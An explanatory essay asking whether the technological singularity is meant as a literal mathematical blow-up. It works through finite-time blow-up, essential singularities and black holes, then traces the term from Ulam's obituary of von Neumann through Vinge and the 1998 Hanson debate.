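# Is the technological "singularity" meant as a literal mathematical blow-up?

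## What would a singularity be if the word were taken literally?

The technological singularity is a turning point in history that some writers expect from accelerating technology, or from intelligence greater than human. Some have in mind machines that design better machines, others a pace of change too fast for people to follow, and others a date past which nobody can forecast. The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a function or a theory stops behaving normally, often because a quantity grows without limit. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke of an "essential singularity" in human history in the 1950s, and readers have argued ever since about how much of the mathematical meaning applies.

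The simplest case is the function 1/x near zero. At x = 1 it equals 1, at x = 0.1 it equals 10, and at x = 0.001 it equals 1,000. As x shrinks toward zero, 1/x goes to infinity, meaning that it passes every finite level. At zero it has no value, because division by zero is undefined. If x is the time left before some date, 1/x passes every finite level before that date. Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up. Under the standard definition, given in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (Ichida, 2026), a solution blows up if it tends to infinity as time approaches some finite T.

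In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an AI-generated proof that the equations of fluid motion can develop a singularity in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) also described the result in terms of equations that "blow up". The result does not imply that water in a pipe will ever move infinitely fast. Caltech's *Pushing the Boundaries of Fluid Equations*, written before the proof, compares the situation to a driving simulation in which the car reaches 50 mph, then 60, then instantly an infinite speed. Anyone watching would conclude that something was wrong with the simulation.

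### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

To model growth, one writes down how fast a quantity grows when it has a given size. A common form is

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the quantity, dA/dt is how fast it is growing, k sets the overall pace, and r sets how strongly A feeds back into its own growth.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year. If r = 1, A grows in proportion to its size, at 10% a year compounded continuously. This is exponential growth. A doubles every 6.9 years, reaches about 2.7 at year 10 and about 22,000 at year 100, and is finite at every date.

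With r = 2, growth again starts at 10% a year, because 1 squared is 1. But the percentage rate is now k times A, so it rises with A: 20% a year when A is 2, 100% a year when A is 10. The quantity reaches 2 at year 5, 10 at year 9, 100 at year 9.9 and 1,000 at year 9.99. At year 10 it is infinite. The formula for the curve is A = 10/(10 - t), which is 1/x again, with the time remaining in place of x. The first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and the endless series adds up to 10 years.

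For any r above 1 the date of the blow-up is

t* = A0^(1-r) / (k(r-1))

where A0 is the starting value. In the example this is 1/(0.1 × 1), or 10 years. Other values of r, with the same start and the same k, give the following.

| r | Kind of growth | A at year 10 | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 2 | never |
| 0.5 | quadratic | 2.25 | never |
| 1 | exponential | 2.72 | never |
| 1.1 | hyperbolic | 2.87 | year 100 |
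| 1.5 | hyperbolic | 4 | year 20 |
| 2 | hyperbolic | infinite | year 10 |

Hyperbolic growth follows a curve of the form C/(t* - t), or a power of that. In the rows for r = 1 and r = 1.1, the two curves differ by only about 5% after ten years, but the r = 1.1 curve becomes infinite ninety years later, while the r = 1 curve never does.

### The test for a blow-up

Nothing obliges growth to follow a power of A. Suppose the speed of growth is some other function of size, dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), because time is distance divided by speed. Add up the steps from the starting value all the way to infinity and the total is

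t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to infinity

If the total is finite, the quantity passes every level by that date; otherwise, it stays finite at every date. Ichida states that when f is positive from A0 upwards and reasonably smooth, blow-up occurs if and only if the integral is finite, and that the integral is then the blow-up time.

In the running example with r = 2, growing from 1 to 10 takes 9 years, from 10 to 100 takes 0.9 years, and from 100 to 1,000 takes 0.09 years. The total approaches 10 years, so the quantity blows up at year 10. With r = 1, every tenfold increase takes 23 years, so the quantity never becomes infinite in finite time.

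Because the integral runs to infinity, whether A blows up depends on how it grows at enormous values. Capping A at one million removes the infinity, but if the cap has no effect below that level, the r = 2 curve follows its old path until about five minutes before the end of year 10. A prediction of a blow-up is therefore very fragile, much more so than a prediction of the steep climb just before it.

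Growth faster than any exponential does not have to blow up. It does under a power law, for any r above 1, but the philosopher Toby Ord shows that the equation dA/dt = A log A is an exception. His example appears in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a study of feedback loops in AI research. If the right side is multiplied by k, still 0.1, and A starts at 2 (at 1 the logarithm is zero and A would never change), the solution is A = 2^(e^(0.1t)). This is a double exponential, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. A is about 6.6 at year 10, 168 at year 20 and 1.1 million at year 30, and by year 50 it has 45 digits. The growth is super-exponential because the percentage rate keeps rising. But the integral of 1/(A log A) is log log A, which increases slowly but without limit, so A is finite at every date.

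Replacing log A with its square is enough to make A blow up, a little after year 14 from the same start. By contrast, Ord's Forethought paper lists a family of equations, each with one more nested logarithm, that produce triple exponentials, quadruple exponentials and so on without a singularity. Ord also gives a simpler example. If some measure grows by 10% in one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continues, the curve is roughly e^(0.05t²), with t in months. Its growth rate rises for ever but it never blows up, so a rising growth rate doesn't prove that a singularity is coming.

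A quantity can also blow up in finite time yet stay small until just before the end. If growth is proportional to e^A, again with k = 0.1 and a start at 1, the blow-up comes early, after about 3.7 years, but A is only about 8 one day before it and about 20 one second before it. On the r = 2 curve, A is already about 3,650 a day before the end. People who picture a singularity usually mean both a vertical asymptote and large values near it, but these are separate properties.

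### Poles and essential singularities

The study of complex numbers gives mathematicians a more exact vocabulary for the point where a function fails. A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is the square root of minus one. Complex numbers fill a plane, so a variable z can approach zero from any direction instead of only from the left or the right.

*Classification of Singularities*, in *A First Course in Complex Analysis*, divides isolated singularities into three types. A removable singularity is a gap in a function that the right value would fill. A pole is a point where the size of the function goes to infinity as you approach from any direction, as 1/z does at zero. An essential singularity is any other isolated singularity.

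The textbook example of the last type is e^(1/z). As z approaches zero from the right, the function grows without bound, and at z = 0.1 it is already about 22,000. From the left, it shrinks toward zero, and at z = -0.1 it is about 0.00005. Along the imaginary axis, its value circles the origin at a distance of exactly 1, faster and faster as z nears zero. The function therefore has no limit at zero, not even infinity.

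By the Casorati–Weierstrass theorem, a function with an essential singularity comes arbitrarily close to every complex number within any disc around that singularity, however small. One can check this by hand for exp(1/z), which equals 5 when 1/z = log 5 + 2πin for any whole number n. Larger values of n put z closer to zero, and n = 1,000 already puts it within 0.0002. The same method works for every target except 0. A stronger theorem of Émile Picard allows at most one such exception near any essential singularity.

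Near a pole, a function's magnitude goes to infinity from every direction. Near an essential singularity, knowing that z is close to the point tells you next to nothing about the function's value. That seems a better image for an unforeseeable future, but a growth curve followed forward in time would not show this unpredictability. The squared-logarithm equation above has the solution exp(1/(k(t* - t))), which is exp(1/z) with z = k(t* - t), so its singularity is essential. But because time runs along a line in one direction, somebody living through the years before t* would see the quantity go to infinity, much as at a pole. Other behaviour appears only with complex values of time, or at least when the date is viewed from both sides.

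### Two places in a black hole

The metaphor's other source is the black hole, a region whose gravity is so strong that light cannot escape it. Physicists have applied the word "singularity" to two places in a black hole, but only one of them is actually a singularity.

One is the centre of a black hole. In general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, matter bends spacetime, and in a standard black hole the curvature increases without limit towards the centre. So do the tidal forces, the differences in pull between one end of a falling body and the other. *Singularity and differentiability at the origin*, a 2025 paper on black hole cores, notes that every classical black hole solution has such a curvature singularity and that no change of coordinates removes it.

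Physicists disagree about whether anything is infinite in an actual black hole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) explains that scientists in most fields treat singular behaviour as a sign that a theory has left the range where it works. Newton's formula for the gravitational energy near a point mass contains a 1/r, and nobody takes the infinity at r = 0 for a fact about nature. Many physicists take the same view of general relativity at the centre of a black hole and hope that a quantum theory of gravity will replace the infinity with something well behaved. Others accept the singularity as a real feature of spacetime. By the most widely accepted criterion, a spacetime is singular if it contains a path that stops after a finite length and cannot be extended. Infinite curvature is, in general, neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

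The other place is the event horizon, the boundary of the region from which nothing returns. For a black hole of the Sun's mass, it would lie about three kilometres from the centre. In the coordinates commonly used for Karl Schwarzschild's solution of 1916, one term is 1/(1 - 2M/r), where r measures distance from the centre and M is the mass in suitable units. At r = 2M this term involves division by zero, which confused physicists for decades. Zenginoğlu (2025) traces how they resolved the confusion in *Bridging time across null horizons*. In 1921 Paul Painlevé and Allvar Gullstrand each found coordinates that behave well at the horizon, without realising that they were describing the same black hole. Georges Lemaître showed in 1933 that the singularity there was fictitious, but physicists agreed only in the late 1950s. *Einstein Against Singularities* (2024) calls the fault "only a pathology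 of the coordinate system".

Longitude has the same sort of fault at the North Pole. If you walk across the pole, your longitude jumps by 180 degrees, though nothing happens to you or to the ground. This is a coordinate singularity, which comes from the choice of coordinates and disappears in a different set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone falling through an event horizon likewise notices nothing unusual. But observers who stay outside see the falling person slow down and fade, apparently frozen just above the horizon, and no signal from beyond it ever reaches them.

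Growth curves can have coordinate singularities too. Take the r = 2 curve and measure 1/A instead of A. It falls in a straight line, from 1 at the start to 0 at year 10, and nothing odd happens to it on arrival. If A were the average time a machine runs between errors, 1/A would be its error rate, and an error rate of zero is a remarkable achievement without being an impossible one. Ord's Forethought paper makes the same point with the percentage of answers that a system gets right. Taking the logarithm of A does not help in this way, because when A grows without bound its logarithm does as well. (Ord uses "essential" for a singularity that is not an artefact of measurement. That is a physicist's usage and has nothing to do with exp(1/z).)

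### What the borrowed word could assert

Someone who announces a singularity in history might be making any of three claims. The strongest is that some quantity will become infinite at a definite date, which is literally a finite-time blow-up. To support this claim, they would need to name the quantity, give a growth law that passes the integral test, and explain why the law should hold however large the quantity gets, because any upper limit would refute the claim.

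A more modest claim is that existing models will fail. Many physicists interpret the centre of a black hole this way, as most people would the car with infinite speed. An infinity in the model may be evidence that the model fails, and the person making this claim expects something finite and so far undescribed to happen instead. A limit on growth would not contradict the claim, because that limit may be what the model left out.

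The remaining possibility is a limit to prediction, like an event horizon beyond which nobody on this side can see. The shape of a growth curve doesn't determine whether forecasters face such a limit. The r = 2 equation reaches infinity, but anyone who trusts it can calculate at year 0 that A will be 100 at year 9.9. Exponential growth in computing power, which never reaches infinity at any date, could still produce a society that nobody today can describe.

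## What did von Neumann mean by an "essential singularity"?

The phrase comes from a single sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (1958), an obituary that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote of his friend for the American Mathematical Society. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter on the futurist Ray Kurzweil, notes that von Neumann never wrote about the idea.

Ulam is describing von Neumann's conversations with friends. He recalls a worry that civilisation might come to value abstract science less, and quotes von Neumann's remark that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". He then describes, in his own words, a conversation about the ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Past that point, human affairs "as we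 know them, could not continue". Ulam then moves on to von Neumann's sense of humour.

Ulam doesn't say when the conversation took place, who else was present or who used the word first. The two men had known each other for about 25 years, so the usual dating to the 1950s is a guess. Ulam also switches from past to present tense, writing that the conversation "centered" on progress, which "gives" the appearance of a singularity. The remark could therefore be von Neumann's view, a view the two men shared, or Ulam's own comment. The first is most likely, since Ulam tells the anecdote to show how von Neumann talked.

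The words "gives the appearance of" also leave open whether there is a singularity ahead, since a process can look as if it is heading for one when it isn't. For example, the r = 2 curve with a cap at one million looks that way until the last five minutes of its ten years. Ulam names no quantity that would become infinite, no law of growth and no date.

The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where von Neumann had been a professor, holds an earlier draft of the obituary (Oppenheimer and Ulam 1958). Ulam sent it to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, the institute's director, on 30 December 1957, and apologised for having written it in haste. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word, but Ulam went on to change quite a few. For example, just before the passage about the singularity, he replaced "divination" of new truths with "intuition". The singularity sentence is the same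 in the draft and in print, so the phrase was neither a late addition nor an editor's change.

### How the paraphrase became a quotation

Many later writers give the sentence as von Neumann's own words. An article in Forbes dated it to 1958, but Robert Smith points out in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes* that von Neumann had died the year before. The Forbes version also leaves out "One conversation centered on", which makes a topic of conversation read as a prediction. EBSCO's reference article *Technological singularity* also says that von Neumann used the term in 1958. The blogger Socrates (2025), in *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity*, presents the sentence as a warning from von Neumann and attributes a "working definition" of the Singularity to him without giving a source.

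More careful writers also make mistakes about the wording. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), correctly says that Ulam "paraphrased" von Neumann, but after the quotation he says that von Neumann "even uses the term". Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, reports that von Neumann was quoted as claiming a "mathematical singularity". Ulam wrote "essential", and it is unclear whether he meant it mathematically.

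### The technical reading

In complex analysis, a function has no limit at an essential singularity, not even infinity. If Ulam meant the term in this sense, it describes a history that loses any settled pattern rather than a quantity that grows forever.

The function sin(1/x) shows what that might look like, with x as the time left before some date. It goes through about 1.4 full cycles between x = 1 and x = 0.1, about 14 between 0.1 and 0.01, and about 143 between 0.01 and 0.001. It stays between -1 and 1 but never settles on a value. In history, this would mean that one way of life replaces another faster and faster, without wealth or knowledge ever becoming infinite. That fits Ulam's phrase "changes in the mode of human life" rather well. But the speed of the changes still increases without limit, so the technical reading does not eliminate infinity altogether.

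The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues for the technical reading in Backreaction's *What is a singularity?* (2014). She warns readers against taking "essential" for a filler word and concludes that von Neumann was probably referring to a breakdown of predictability. Her example is e^(-1/x). To see the point, take a quantity that is zero until time 0 and follows e^(-1/t) afterwards. At time 0 its slope is zero, and so is the rate at which the slope changes, and so on through every further derivative. Somebody who had recorded every value up to then would forecast zero for ever, but by t = 1 the quantity is 0.37. The forecast fails although nothing has become infinite. (The flat half has to be added by hand. Hossenfelder says that the function goes neatly to zero at x = 0, which is true only from the positive side. From the negative side it goes to infinity.)

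This example doesn't fit Ulam's sentence well. The observer sees nothing unusual before time 0, whereas Ulam describes a singularity that people can apparently see coming because progress is accelerating.

The obituary itself contains better evidence for the technical reading. Ulam was writing about a mathematician for other mathematicians, most of whom would have recognised the term. In the next paragraph he says that von Neumann liked to comment on history and society "with a mathematician's formulation", often ironically. Some of these jokes depended on statements that are true only of the empty set, just as "all unicorns are white" is true because there are no unicorns. "Essential singularity" could easily be a formulation of this kind, perhaps a half-serious one.

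### History as analytic continuation

On the same page, Ulam writes that von Neumann used his extremely detailed knowledge of the past to make political forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation".

Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where its original formula works. The series 1 + x + x² + x³ + ... adds up to 1/(1 - x) as long as x lies between -1 and 1. At x = 2 the series becomes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + ..., which grows forever, but 1/(1 - x) still has a value there, -1. An analytic function equals a series of this type near every point where it is defined, and its values on any short stretch determine its values everywhere that continuation along a given path can reach. Someone who knew a small piece of the curve exactly could in principle work out the rest, so comparing forecasting to analytic continuation makes forecasting sound more reliable than it is.

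To extend the function, one writes a series around a known point that works as far out as the nearest singularity, moves to a new point within that range, and repeats the process. For 1/(1 - x), the singularity is at x = 1, so a series centred on 0 reaches a distance of 1, one centred on 0.9 reaches only 0.1, and one centred on 0.99 only 0.01. Steps along the real number line therefore never get past x = 1. With complex numbers one can go around the singularity, for instance through the point i, which is about 1.41 away from it, but a forecaster who has only the past to work from cannot do this.

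Ulam's two phrases fit together. Von Neumann extends the curve of history forwards, and a singularity is where his method would stop working. The draft gives this reading some support. Ulam first wrote "analytic prolongation", which is close to the French name for the technique, then corrected it to the standard English term, "analytic continuation", so he evidently meant it as mathematics. The correction also weakens any argument from the printed wording, in which human affairs that "could not continue" seem to echo "continuation" on the next page, because Ulam's first version did not have that echo.

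The picture also doesn't distinguish an essential singularity from a pole, since continuation along a line stops at both. Ulam's mathematical language is a good reason to think that he meant "singularity" mathematically, but only weak evidence that he meant "essential" that way too. And he applied the phrase to forecasts of politics and war, where he thought the method had a mixed record. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were right, but after it he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost immediately.

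### The ordinary reading

"Essential" can also mean fundamental, and both men used it that way. Later in the obituary, in a technical passage on algebra, Ulam writes of "the essential result" of a paper. Von Neumann wrote in 1955 of an "essential safety factor" in the growth of industry. On this reading, an essential singularity in history is a fundamental break, and the adjective implies nothing about limits or infinities.

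The subject of the conversation also suggests that "essential" was not meant in its strict mathematical sense. People who see progress accelerating usually imagine something that keeps rising, which suggests a pole. The strict sense would rule out a pole, and nothing else in the sentence suggests that Ulam wanted to do that.

The word "singularity" almost certainly came from mathematics, since von Neumann and Ulam were both mathematicians. "Essential" could be a precise mathematical term, an ordinary adjective, or a word that Ulam liked because it was both. The text does not settle which.

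### Von Neumann's own account of the crisis

In June 1955, twenty months before von Neumann died, Fortune published his essay *Can We Survive Technology?* The magazine had asked prominent Americans to imagine the next 25 years, and according to The Free Press, his contribution was much less cheerful than the rest. The essay does not use the word "singularity", but it is the best evidence of what he thought about accelerating technology at the time.

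Since the eighteenth century, industry had made energy, control and communication cheaper and faster. Von Neumann thought this had mostly enlarged the area that human activities affected, rather than shortening the time they took, because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. People used the extra speed to run bigger operations in the same time. Companies and states grew, and the room for growth absorbed the tensions that technology created. This room was the safety factor, and by the 1950s it was running out because the Earth has a fixed size.

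Von Neumann took his clearest examples from war. By 1940 even the larger countries of continental Western Europe were too small to survive a major military defeat. Soon, he thought, existing nations would be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. Climate control, which he expected within decades, would tie countries together even more tightly, since measures taken in the Arctic might change the weather in temperate regions.

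This argument doesn't require an infinite quantity, because any steady expansion reaches a finite limit at a finite date. As an invented example, if the area affected by some technology starts at 1% of the Earth's surface and doubles every 20 years, it covers the whole planet after about 133 years. That growth is exponential. Linear growth would also cover the planet, but later.

His remark about human reaction times counts against a literal blow-up. For the pace of change to become infinite, the time each step takes would have to shrink towards zero. If people have to react at each step, their reaction time sets a minimum. Von Neumann came closest to a growth law in *Defense in Atomic War*, where he estimated that the overall capacity of computing machines had nearly doubled every year since 1945. He found the resulting thousandfold increase in a decade astounding, but this is exponential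 growth, which is finite at every date.

The essay therefore supports reading the singularity as a crisis, and to some extent as a limit to prediction. Von Neumann thought that nobody could say when or how the crisis would end, and that most early guesses about the social effects of new technology turn out wrong. He expected people to need new political forms, but he didn't think the end of familiar arrangements had to mean the end of humanity, and he took some hope from the fact that people had come through earlier tests. This is close to Ulam's phrase about human affairs "as we know them". But Ulam never connects the conversation with the essay, and von Neumann may have shared a stranger idea with a friend than he would have published in a business magazine.

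Other evidence also suggests that he was thinking of a crisis. The Nation's *The World John von Neumann Built* describes him coming home from bomb work at Los Alamos in 1945 and telling his wife that he foresaw disaster if people could not keep pace with what they created. Ananyo Bhattacharya credits von Neumann with coining the term in Literary Hub's *The Real Life and Times of the Scientist Who Inspired Dr Strangelove*, an extract from his biography of von Neumann, though Ulam's sentence is not enough to prove that. Bhattacharya adds that people still debate whether von Neumann meant something good or bad. William Poundstone, in *The doomsday calculation* (2019), goes further and interprets the original singularity as an event that could not be predicted from anything before it, perhaps even doomsday. But Ulam describes an acceleration that people had already noticed, so his singularity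 cannot be entirely without warning.

Vinge, whose own idea of the singularity centers on superhuman intelligence, noted that it is missing here and wrote that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of "normal progress". The essay supports this reading. Its main subjects are nuclear energy, automation, communications and the weather, and the automatic machines it describes do calculations, keep accounts and control factories. Von Neumann did have ideas that might have led him further. According to Bhattacharya, he proved in a 1948 lecture that information-processing machines could in some circumstances reproduce and evolve. But neither his essay nor Ulam's sentence connects such machines with the acceleration of history.

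## Did Vinge think that anything would become infinite?

Vinge did not think that anything would become infinite, and he said so three times in a 1998 set of replies to critics. He had been less explicit before then. He never gave infinity as his reason for choosing the word "singularity", but he also described machines building better machines at shorter and shorter intervals, which a reader could take for a literal blow-up.

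### The column, the essay and the interviews

Vinge first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and in January 1983 he published a column about the idea in Omni magazine. In the passage quoted by the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own. When that happens, he writes, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole".

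Vinge doesn't mention the infinite curvature at the center of a black hole, or any other quantity that grows. He wanted an image of something nobody can see into, and the event horizon would have been a better one. As a novelist, he was worried because he thought realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future had become impossible. He thought an author who set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

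In his 1993 essay for a NASA symposium, Vinge called the singularity "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", meaning that existing models will fail. He also wrote that science-fiction writers felt an "opaque wall across the future", a limit to prediction.

One of the essay's two phrases about growth is "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". Taken strictly, "exponential" rules out an infinity, because exponential growth stays finite at any finite time. But people also use the word for anything that speeds up, and Vinge doesn't specify a curve.

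The other phrase could describe a blow-up. Vinge saw no reason why progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". If the first generation of machines takes two years to build its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations pass in four years. But if the generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit. The intervals still shrink every time, and about 12,000 generations fit into the first ten years, but there is no date by which infinitely many have passed. Vinge's sentence fits both cases, as well as a sequence that stops after five generations.

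Vinge cared more about the kind of mind than about its speed. He called a mind like ours that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of a dog's experience, and he evidently thought it would not. If that is right, even an infinitely fast dog would not produce a singularity in his sense, while a different kind of mind might produce one at a modest speed.

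The clearest evidence from before 1998 is *Singular Visionary*, a 1995 interview in Wired. Kelly, the interviewer, described a singularity as the point where a function "goes infinite" and asked what that meant for a culture. Vinge called his own vision "very narrow". He said that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, smarter ones would soon follow, and that he used the name because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". He didn't correct Kelly's definition, but he gave a different reason for the name when he could easily have endorsed Kelly's. In a 2001 interview with Locus he gave much the same reason, saying that the future would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from us.

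### Three denials

The economist Robin Hanson felt that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to test the idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and 13 did. I. J. Good, whose "intelligence explosion" Vinge had quoted in 1993, was invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to the comments, and the argument continued for two weeks in September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for people with high hopes for radical technology.

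Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, made a mathematical objection. He wrote that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that such a term is always present. He meant that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that tried to take off from the rest of humanity.

A resistive term in an equation subtracts from growth, as friction slows motion. In the earlier r = 2 equation, dA/dt = 0.1A², A starts at 1 and becomes infinite at year 10. If we subtract 0.0001A³ from the growth rate, A levels off at 1,000, though it reaches 100 only 17 days later than before. If we subtract 0.05A instead, a steady drag of 5% a year, A still becomes infinite, at about year 13.9. To prevent a blow-up, the resistance has to outgrow whatever drives the growth, and it isn't obvious that power failures would.

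In his reply, Vinge "certainly" agreed that his version of a singularity "does not imply that anything become 'infinite'", though he said that some of the barriers we regard as immutable might be misconceptions and that it would be interesting to see how the resistive term showed itself. He disagreed only on the practical question of whether those who took off would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Benford thought they would, but Vinge expected them to have their own infrastructure before long.

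Vinge's second denial came in his reply to Damien Broderick, an Australian writer whose book on the subject called the event "the Spike". Broderick had passed on a list by the transhumanist Anders Sandberg of what people mean by a singularity. The meanings included a transformation into something more than human, the point where an S-shaped curve of progress begins to slow, and lastly a "Wall, or Prediction Horizon", after which events become too weird to predict or understand. Vinge said that the wall was part of what he had wanted to convey. He had borrowed the word "singularity" from general relativity, where he assumed it had come from mathematics, as a term for a place "where a smooth simple model fails and some more complicated description is necessary". He repeated that he did not claim anything becomes infinite.

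By that definition, even a mathematical singularity need not involve infinity. The function |x|, which equals x for positive numbers and -x for negative ones, has a corner at zero. No single smooth formula describes it on both sides, but its value at the corner is 0.

Peter McCluskey disliked the word "singularity" and proposed replacing it with "the transcendence" or "the transcension". He thought the idea was useful because it jolted people out of expecting progress to follow a straight line and into expecting an S-shaped curve. Unfortunately, he wrote, the word's mathematical connotations encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect a square wave instead. A square wave jumps instantly from one level to another, so its slope is infinite at the jump, but its height is always finite. McCluskey was therefore objecting more to the idea of infinitely fast change than to the idea of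 an infinite quantity of anything.

Vinge agreed, answering that the "greatest weakness" of the word "singularity" was probably the implication that something goes infinite, "which I certainly did not mean". He liked "the transcendence", which avoided that reading, though he noted that people sometimes associate it with religious transformations. In another reply, he said that he did not expect superhumans to be able to compute effectively with infinite numbers.

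One commentator, Alexander Chislenko, was once drawn to an idea closer to a literal infinity. In Brin and colleagues' *Vinge's Singularity Concept* (2013), a reprint of the comments, he recalls a graph that his father, a theoretical biologist, drew for him in the early 1970s. It plotted the time that complexity takes to double, from the formation of galaxies to recent technology, as a straight line falling to meet the axis in 2030. A doubling time of zero would be a true blow-up, but the scale was logarithmic, so the axis stood for some small positive number. By 1998 Chislenko no longer believed in a single point after which development would "infinitely speed up".

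### How fast is vertical?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that people were using "singularity" to mean three things. He called the first Verticality, "a point in time at which the speed of technological development becomes extremely great". The second was Superintelligence, "the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence". The third was Unpredictability, "a point in time beyond which we can predict nothing", except perhaps what follows directly from physics. Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether all three belonged to the definition. He asked, for example, whether there would have been a singularity if the first two came true and the third failed.

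Bostrom's definition of "Verticality" involves an extremely great speed, but a finite one. The name suggests an infinity only because a vertical line has an infinite slope. Vinge replied that verticality was "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and he believed in it mostly by analogy with the past.

*Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (Hanson, 1998) quotes Vinge's analogy. Before humans, life adapted by natural selection, which Vinge describes as a kind of simulation that can run no faster than the world. Humans can run simulations in their heads, so they adapt several orders of magnitude faster. Now they are building devices that run simulations faster than brains do, and the speed-up may have "the appearance of 'Verticality' over the human phase".

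Vinge's claim is about how much faster progress is in one phase than in the phase before, and a finite ratio is enough. If machines made progress a thousand times faster than people, they would make thirty years of human progress in eleven days, which would look vertical on a chart marked in years. Eleven days is about 260 hours. In notes added to the 1993 essay ten years later, Vinge defined a "hard takeoff" as a transition to superhuman control that takes just a few hundred hours, though he doesn't say how he arrived at that figure. A "soft takeoff" would take decades, or more than a century. In 1998 he imagined one or two further phases after the machines, a conjecture he called "frail and indefensible", but a mathematical blow-up would need an endless series of phases.

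Hanson set out what an infinity would require. He reduced Vinge's position to two claims, the first being that smarter entities produce even smarter ones faster. Some people, he wrote, picture this as a single engineer who works on making itself 1% smarter. They assume that intelligence multiplies productivity, so that a mind twice as smart does the same job in half the time, and that becoming another 1% smarter never gets any harder. Under those assumptions, the engineer's intelligence follows the r = 2 curve in small steps and reaches infinity in a finite time. If the first 1% takes a month, the second takes slightly less, and the infinite series of steps takes 101 months in total, or about eight and a half years.

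Hanson disputed the assumption that the job stays equally hard, because people make the easy improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and the value of further schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve more slowly over time. Average IQ scores rose steadily throughout the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers made chip designers much more capable, but their task also got harder, so Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, didn't speed up. In the example, if the difficulty of each step rises exactly as fast as the engineer's intelligence, every 1% improvement always takes a month, and the result is ordinary exponential growth of about 13% a year.

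Vinge had already given up the infinity, but he still expected rapid acceleration, and the same examples count against that too. On the email list, Hanson made timing the central issue. He said most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become almost unimaginable over a billion years. Vinge's view was radical because he suggested this would probably happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Hanson understood the argument to be that progress speeds up when the processors involved do. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the hundred thousand years up to about a century ago, although brains ran no faster, and that computers had since become vastly faster without much increase in the rate of progress.

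Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, answered that there might be a threshold that computers were still too weak to have crossed. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument. He calculated that even if computing power came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its current rate, the economy would double perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind. An economy that doubles every two years grows about a thousandfold in twenty years, which would be astonishing by historical standards but still finite.

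The transhumanist philosopher Max More came closest to rejecting the mathematics itself. He wrote that the "whole mathematical notion of a Singularity" fits poorly with the world of people, institutions and economies, but his reasons are about delay. A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of others, would have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would mostly work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. He also doubted that human-level AI would lead straight to superintelligence, pointing out that humans already have human-level intelligence and haven't yet made themselves much smarter. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with large improvements in intelligence taking years, decades or even centuries.

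Vinge replied briefly to More's point about delay. He referred More to the analogy with evolution as his reason for expecting a "superfast" transition, and added that a slow one would be far safer and that he hoped for one. This reply is weak because, although an analogy with two past phases gives some reason to expect a third, Vinge didn't discuss the particular things More had listed that would slow the transition down.

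Vinge said more about how the singularity might fail to happen. He proposed a half-serious "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", by which the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of hardware power. If hardware power doubles every two years, that maximum rises by the same fixed amount every two years, so exponential growth in hardware allows only linear growth in software. This is in effect a resistive term. In *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) ranked the possibilities as if for a bet, which he called a "really foolish" thing to do. He put a very hard takeoff first and no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage software complexity.

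### Goldfish

Vinge remarked that in earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human's. The 1998 commentators objected most often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable.

Hanson restated this claim as saying that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, and he thought the comparison was a bad one. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they can't think abstractly, whereas humans can, and have sciences such as computer science and neuroscience that already apply to many kinds of mind. Groups of people can also understand and manage things too complex for any single member. Hanson saw a view of the future that "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than a sharp horizon. He complained that the word "unknowable" had stopped a great many clever people from thinking past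 a certain point, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who used it that way.

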